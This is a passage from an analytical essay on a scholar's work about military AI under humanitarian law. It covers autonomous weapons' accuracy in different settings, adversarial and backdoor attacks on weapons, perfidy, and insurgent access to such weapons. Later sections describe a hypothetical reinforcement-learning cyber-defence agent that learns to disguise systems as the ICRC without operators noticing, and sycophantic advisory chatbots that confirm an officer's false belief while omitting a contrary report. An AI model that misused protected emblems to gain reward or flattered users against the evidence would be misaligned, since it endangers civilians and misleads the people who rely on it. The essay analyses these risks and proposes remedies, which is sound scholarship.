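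Finally, the commander should ask whether an ordinary weapon would do the job better. Kwik offers a chart for weighing the particular benefits of AI against the difficulty of using it lawfully. Many supposed benefits of autonomous weapons are not unique to them. For example, a remote-controlled drone also keeps soldiers out of danger. The case for autonomy is strongest where speed matters or radio links won't work. The choice is mostly a question of military usefulness, but it becomes a legal one if the ordinary weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians.

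### Why a good weapon can be unlawful in the next town

In an invented example, an AWS detects 95% of the military targets it encounters and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian objects as targets. An officer might reasonably call that accurate. The table shows its expected results in three places.

| Setting | Military targets | Civilian objects | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
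|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Town | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Large battlefield | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| Closed-off quarry | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |

In the town, about two thirds of the detections are wrong, although the software is no worse there than on the battlefield. The town has so many civilian objects that the 2% the software mistakes for targets outnumber the real targets. To bring the share of wrong detections in the town down to 2%, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 5,000. A commander who can lure the same ten targets into the quarry gets that result without changing the software.

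The share of wrong detections isn't enough to determine whether an attack is lawful. On the battlefield the weapon still flags ten civilian objects, and it matters greatly whether those are empty sheds or full buses. The calculation also assumes that the 2% rate is the same everywhere, but it may rise sharply if the town's buses look like troop carriers. The weapon could then flag every bus on the route.

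Kwik judges an attack's lawfulness by the setting in which the weapon is used. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation to military lawyers in Brussels, Kwik (2026) presented the claim that an AI system is unlawful if it cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, then asked what happens if the army uses it in a desert. Even a poor classifier would not hit civilians there, because none would be present.

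According to a 2026 paper from GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, autonomous weapons cannot distinguish reliably in cities. Kwik could accept this and keep his method, since commanders applying his tests would then reject such weapons in cities but could still allow them elsewhere. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, makes a more fundamental objection. He thinks critics who infer from a weapon's unreliability that its use violates distinction misunderstand the principle itself.

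Kwik's approach is better than a single verdict for all places, because the numbers vary so much between them. But the desert is a convenient example. Kwik himself has argued, with Van Engers, that military incentives drive AI towards complex and crowded environments. If armies most want these weapons where the tests are hardest to pass, lawful uses may exist without being the ones armies are paying for.

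### When there is no time for the flowchart

The flowcharts assume that a commander stops to think. Human Rights Watch warned in June 2026 that the speed and scale of AI-supported warfare erode careful judgement, and the legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey gave the same warning a month later. *Algorithmic fog of war* already describes the pressure to match an opponent's tempo, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act faster than a commander can intervene.

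Scale may be a bigger problem than speed. A headquarters that launches 200 attacks a day and spends half an hour checking each needs 100 hours of staff time a day. It will probably spend three minutes on each instead, and the completed form will look much the same as it would after a half-hour check.

Kwik places the most important decisions before launch, so the commander doesn't have to keep up with the machine in flight. Reviewers and engineers do the slow work months earlier and give the commander a short IOE. Attack scope then limits how much violence one judgement can cover. A commander who has no time even for this shortened check has no basis for saying the attack is lawful, and should not launch it.

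That argument supports the tests as a statement of what the law requires. It is less convincing as a prediction of what armies will do, because an army in a hurry can group more targets into one attack or write a broader IOE. The check will last only if superiors accept fewer attacks as a result.

### From book to toolkit

In his review, Laugrand praises Kwik for paying attention to the operational environment, which he thinks other legal writers too often neglect. He also finds the book so technical that it suits mainly specialists, and complains that it sometimes skims over the rules of IHL. The technicality is a problem for a book about busy commanders, though they could use the flowcharts without reading the chapters behind them. The complaint about IHL is fair at least for the IOE, because the claim that leaving it makes an attack indiscriminate would change what commanders may do and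 so needs a full legal defence.

The toolkit that Kwik presented in Brussels on 25 June 2026 may reach more people. He wants to give developers, buyers, commanders and operators a shared vocabulary, because each faces a different part of the same problem. A developer may struggle to turn "distinction" into a specification, while a lawyer may not know which technical details to ask about.

The toolkit starts from legal norms and lists the factors that bear on them, such as the presence of civilians, the training data and the design of the interface. It explains how to evaluate each factor and how it relates to others. Some factors compensate for each other, some involve trade-offs, and some combinations are dangerous or even critically dangerous. One factor is the delay between a weapon's impact and its users noticing it. If the weapon fires quickly, a long delay would let the same mistake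 happen many times before anyone could react.

This suits the subject better in one respect than a flowchart, which takes one question at a time, because many failures come from two weaknesses that would each be tolerable alone. It is less useful to someone who needs a yes or no within ten minutes. In June, Kwik was still asking the audience for feedback on the toolkit and asking whether defence ministries might want to use it. He gave them a link and announced an open-access launch for the last quarter of 2026, but a web search in early December found no notice of its release.

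## What if the enemy deceives the weapon, rebels obtain it, or the AI itself misleads?

The tests for a lawful attack assume that the commander wants to obey the law, the army has reviewed the weapon, and nobody has tampered with it. Kwik has also written about situations where one of these assumptions fails. His most developed work on these situations is about an enemy who deliberately makes the weapon misjudge what is in front of it.

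### When fooling a weapon is an attack

In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that looked ordinary to people but that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, with about 90% confidence, whichever way they turned it. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) considers how IHL would apply if an army used such an object against an enemy's AI.

Some anti-AI countermeasures change what a system perceives in the field, so the adversary doesn't need access to the system. Others corrupt the data a system learns from, perhaps months before anyone uses the system. A backdoor combines the two, because the adversary corrupts the training data so that the system works normally until it is shown a chosen trigger in the field. A whole fleet often runs on the same model, so one backdoor could affect every machine in it.

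Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and using a plastic turtle to deceive a weapon is not in itself violent. Cyber operations raised the same problem, and many lawyers now regard an operation as an attack if whoever launched it could foresee that it would injure people or damage objects. Kwik applies this test to anti-AI countermeasures. Whether a countermeasure counts as an attack matters because proportionality and many of the precautions bind only the attacker. If each side can plausibly call the other the attacker, civilians may get none of that protection.

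Kwik sorts countermeasures by what the adversary wants the system to do:

| Kwik's name for the strategy | What the adversary wants | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | The system fires on its own side | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | The system fires on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | The system wastes its fire on anything else | If the adversary can reasonably foresee harm |
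| False negative | The system overlooks the adversary's forces | Usually not |
| Random drop | The system makes more mistakes of any kind | If the adversary can reasonably foresee harm |

Kwik leaves some room for disagreement about false negatives, since a lawyer could call one an attack if it did enough damage to the enemy's military capacity.

### Turtles at the market

In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik imagines a town that Alpha occupies and guards with AI-controlled sentry guns. Its opponent, Beta, has turtle figurines handed out at the Friday market, and the guns shoot dozens of people carrying them home. The outrage forces Alpha to withdraw the guns. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack carried out through Alpha's weapons, because Beta wanted the guns to kill civilians, and that it violated the ban on attacking civilians.

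Now suppose Beta only wants to distract the guns while its soldiers cross a field. It places the turtles along a wall outside the town and doesn't care what the guns hit, but it knows that farm workers walk home past the wall at five. Under the Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of parts of the law of war, Beta would be responsible as an attacker if it intended indiscriminate fire. If Beta only foresaw such fire, the attacker's duties would apparently stay with Alpha.

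Kwik disagrees with the manual here. Under his test, Beta is the attacker if it can foresee that the guns will hit the workers. Beta then has to weigh their deaths against the advantage of crossing the field, and take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the workers have gone home. Alpha often can't detect the trick before the guns fire, so Kwik thinks the workers would lose the protection that an attacker owes them if Beta weren't treated as the attacker.

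If Beta were not the attacker, it would not have to make a proportionality assessment, but it would still have to take constant care to spare civilians and could not set off a rampage in a crowded street. In either case, Alpha must monitor its guns, intervene when they start shooting at farm workers, and protect the guns against tricks it can foresee and identify. A violation by Beta doesn't release Alpha from its own obligations to civilians.

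The test is least satisfactory when the sabotage happens long before the harm. If Beta corrupts the guns' training data a month before Alpha deploys them, without knowing where they will go, Kwik thinks the harm is probably too abstract for a proportionality assessment. That is realistic, but the same flaw could affect every gun Alpha owns. Beta would then have fewer duties for a more dangerous operation because it acted early and from a distance. Beta cannot ignore the obvious, because the test includes the word "reasonably", but Kwik concedes it is hard to say how certain the harm must be. With a swarm of drones that coordinate among themselves, perhaps neither side could predict the result.

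William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, takes a different view in Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). He writes that it may be difficult to call it an attack when a defender deflects a weapon without choosing a new target, because the violence is still that of the side that fired it. Ukraine and Russia use electronic warfare to make incoming missiles miss. If Kwik's test applied to such defences, a city that diverted a missile from a power station could become an attacker because it foresaw that the missile would land on houses. Kwik wrote his test only for countermeasures specific to AI, and he could reply that the side deploying a weapon can detect jamming more easily than a hidden pattern. But that doesn't fully explain why the defender's duties should change.

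Kwik has since received funding for a project on the law governing defences against enemy AI, and Boothby hopes it will clarify these cases. Military planners are also interested in the subject. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, has used interviews, a workshop and scenarios to study how opponents might counter AI-enabled forces and what that would mean for NATO.

### From camouflage to perfidy

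IHL allows armies to deceive each other with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. A fighter commits perfidy when he leads the enemy to believe that the law protects him, for instance by pretending to surrender, and intends to betray that belief. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy.

A pattern that hides Beta's soldiers from a camera resembles camouflage. A different pattern might make Alpha's autonomous tank classify them as ICRC staff, so that they can walk past it and shoot Alpha's soldiers behind it. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that this was not perfidy, because a machine only executes its programming and can't be deceived. He thought the case for perfidy would be stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike.

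By June 2026 he had come to a different conclusion. In Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's AI classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. The three authors call this perfidy, although no human misread a signal, because the system held back as the law requires and the other side deliberately exploited that restraint. They cite Kwik's earlier article for the stricter reading but don't mention that he had preferred it.

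The newer view is more convincing. Under the old one, an army that programmed its weapons to respect medical convoys would make its soldiers easier to kill, and so would have a reason to remove the programming. But Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, so White, Kwik and Velenczei have to rely on the rule's purpose rather than its wording.

Intent would also be hard to prove. Beta's technicians can't see which label Alpha's tank assigns to the soldiers, only that it doesn't shoot at them. They may think they have invented better camouflage. White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their argument to deliberate deception, so these technicians would probably not be guilty of perfidy. Alpha would still have the same reason as before to stop trusting the ICRC label.

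Beta could also make Alpha's system detect dozens of civilians on the roof of an empty arms depot, so that an attack seems disproportionate. Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because nobody is in danger, though he thinks one could reasonably argue the opposite.

### Autonomous weapons in rebel hands

Beta could be a poor insurgent group, since it needs only a 3D printer and skilled technicians to make its turtles. Insurgents may also acquire autonomous weapons. In *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups*, Kwik (2023) traced such a weapon from its likely suppliers and transport routes to its use by the group. IHL binds armed groups as well as states, so the insurgents' basic duties are clear. It is less clear what a state must do before giving them the weapon.

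Kwik found no explicit duty for states to review weapons they intend only to pass on, or to give the recipients technical training. He expects both omissions to make violations more likely. A rebel commander could receive a drone that nobody has tested for the local terrain, with no error rates and nobody to explain its settings. Even a commander who wanted to obey the law could hardly apply Kwik's tests to it.

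The remedies depend on states because Kwik thinks they have the most influence over both supply and use. In Yoon's (2023) summary of them in *A Match Made in Hell?*, a state that is the main or only source can control who gets the weapon, and a supplier can influence how the group uses it. States that supply nothing can put pressure on those that do. Kwik takes the Arms Trade Treaty as evidence that restricting transfers can reduce violations, and briefly suggests that a future legal framework could require suppliers to train recipients thoroughly.

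Kwik argues that states can have purely strategic reasons to adopt these measures, so his case doesn't depend on suppliers caring about civilians. A sponsor might, for example, want to avoid a massacre that would turn the local population against its allies. But some sponsors may want their allies to terrorise that population, and this argument gives them no reason to adopt the measures.

The referee reports on the draft of *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* are public. One referee complained that the draft lumped armed groups together as "nefarious actors", although some comply with IHL. The referee also thought it failed to say which violations autonomous weapons would cause, and suspected that its real subject was the transfer of weapons in general. The other referee recommended accepting the draft as it stood. Much of the argument would indeed apply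 to missiles or mines. But the user of an autonomous weapon needs to know much more about how it makes mistakes, so the missing duties of review and training matter more than they would for a rifle.

Yoon's main objection is that armed groups can buy commercial drones without a state's help. The World Economic Forum (2022) had already warned that open-source AI and light onboard processors made it possible to turn a camera drone into a home-made autonomous weapon. CESCUBE's undated commentary *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Governance Deficit* describes armed groups and smaller states gaining access to commercial drones and open-source autonomy software. The ICRC (June 2026) predicted that autonomous weapons will proliferate and that users, including armed groups and criminal organisations, will violate IHL with them.

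These sources are better evidence that armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons than that they have used them. Yoon's examples from Yemen and Syria are armed drones, and she doesn't show that they selected their own targets. CESCUBE points to the Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which UN experts thought might have attacked convoys autonomously. But Turkish-backed forces had the drone, so the case is weak evidence of what a group can do without a state sponsor.

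Cheap drones and open software therefore weaken Kwik's safeguards most when a group can build its own weapons. An export licence can't stop someone from downloading software, and a home-made weapon has no supplier to review it or train its users. The safeguards still make sense for weapons that a group can't build, and states may influence home-made ones too. The World Economic Forum article cites a report that Iran's Quds Force had supplied training. Yoon wants states to work with technology companies as well. This could help with drones that a manufacturer still controls, but not with code that is already public.

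### Could an AI teach itself to pose as the Red Cross?

In the cases discussed so far, somebody chose to deceive or misuse a weapon. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Articles of War, 2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who runs a defence technology company, ask what would happen if nobody made that choice. They consider software that defends a military computer network, which lawyers had regarded as one of the less controversial uses of AI.

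Suppose an army uses reinforcement learning to train a defensive agent, which tries out actions and gets a higher reward the fewer cyberattacks succeed. The agent is allowed to set up decoys that make part of the network look like something else. ICRC systems may appear less often in the records of past attacks, and texts on the internet state that the organisation is legally protected. If the agent tries a decoy that looks like an ICRC system and attacks decrease, the reward makes it more likely to use that decoy again. The agent can learn this without any programmer suggesting it, and the operators might not notice.

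An AI agent's misuse of a protected emblem would still be illegal. Perfidy requires an intention to deceive, but Article 38 of Additional Protocol I prohibits any improper use of these emblems. Kwik and Wiese conclude that it doesn't matter whether the operators foresaw the misuse, or whether the decoy fooled a person, a machine or nobody. Posing as an ordinary civilian network seems to be lawful if the agent only defends, but lawyers disagree about posing as the enemy. Online, a red cross on a fake website clearly counts as an emblem, but it is unclear whether an internet address or a pattern of data traffic does.

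Kwik and Wiese offer a hypothesis and describe no experiment or real incident in which an agent did this. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) also says that they "theorise". They call the agent's choice "mathematically straightforward" if the disguise minimises attacks, but an agent that learns by trial and error would have to experience that benefit first. In a simulation, the designers would have to include attackers who spare the ICRC, and on a real network many criminals may not care about the emblem. An agent that can draw on texts about the ICRC might find the disguise more easily, because it would not have to discover it by chance. Researchers could test this by giving agents a simulated network, some law-abiding attackers and a free choice of decoys, and counting how many choose the ICRC.

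The proposed remedies are worth having even before anyone runs that test. Developers can add supervised training in which people mark certain names, signs and addresses as forbidden, although Kwik and Wiese warn that this is technically difficult when an agent has very many possible actions. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem with a certificate of authenticity, and has tried it at an exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre. Kwik and Wiese think an agent would be extremely unlikely to fake the certificate. An attacker who checks for the certificate could then ignore an imitation emblem, but only if the real organisations have adopted the digital emblem.

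### The assistant that agrees too readily

Armies also use AI that only gives advice. The Dutch army, for example, is developing a chatbot called DefGPT for use in wartime. In *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik (2025) examined sycophancy, the tendency of such systems to agree with their users even when the users are wrong.

The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025) gives two reasons for the tendency. Language models learn from human writing, which is mostly polite and affirming. During development, people also rate answers more highly if the answers match their own beliefs, and training on those ratings rewards agreement.

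Suppose an officer believes a weapons depot is empty of civilians and asks the AI assistant to confirm this, but someone reported that morning that a family had moved in to shelter from the bombing. If the assistant confirms the officer's belief and leaves out the report, the officer may think that two sources agree when there is only one. The officer then assesses proportionality on the assumption that a strike would kill no civilians.

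People also make this mistake without AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics* describes a US drone strike that killed ten civilians, which the Air Force's inspector general blamed on confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects to see. Kwik expects sycophantic AI to worsen such biases in the short term and lead military organisations to trust their systems too much in the long term. *Algorithmic Doctrinal Reinforcement* (2026), published in a military journal in India, describes AI as a potential echo chamber for the commander.

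A Princeton study from February 2026 gives some support to the first of these predictions. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) reported that, in the study, a popular chatbot's default replies made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The officer at the depot faces the same danger of becoming surer but no better informed. But the study tested a general chatbot, not a military system, and an army can't learn from it which current model is worst.

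The prediction of overtrust is less well supported. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, pointed to two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made targeting decisions with a replica of a real AI support system. The researchers had looked for automation bias, or too much deference to a machine, but found strong evidence that participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when an attack would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the advice reduced this aversion.

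These experiments are serious evidence against Kwik's claim about overtrust, though they don't refute it. Soldiers may resist a machine's recommendation to strike and still welcome one that matches their own judgment. Kwik also expects overtrust to build up in an organisation over time, which a short experiment can't show. But his claim is a theory, and the experiments are a reason not to assume that soldiers will believe whatever they see on the screen.

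Kwik recommends reducing sycophancy by changing the models and how people use them. Developers can train a model on conversations in which someone corrects a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing with one. Armies can teach officers to avoid wording that invites agreement, for example by asking "Who is in the depot?" instead of "The depot is clear, isn't it?" Kwik considers training officers necessary because developers can't remove sycophancy completely. He also proposes tools and procedures for cases where it still appears.

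Training users is probably the less reliable of the two remedies, because officers are most likely to ask leading questions when they are tired and convinced of the answer. An army could reduce that risk by having a second person, who doesn't know what the officer expects, question the assistant and check the original reports. That takes a few minutes and would have a good chance of finding the family in the depot.
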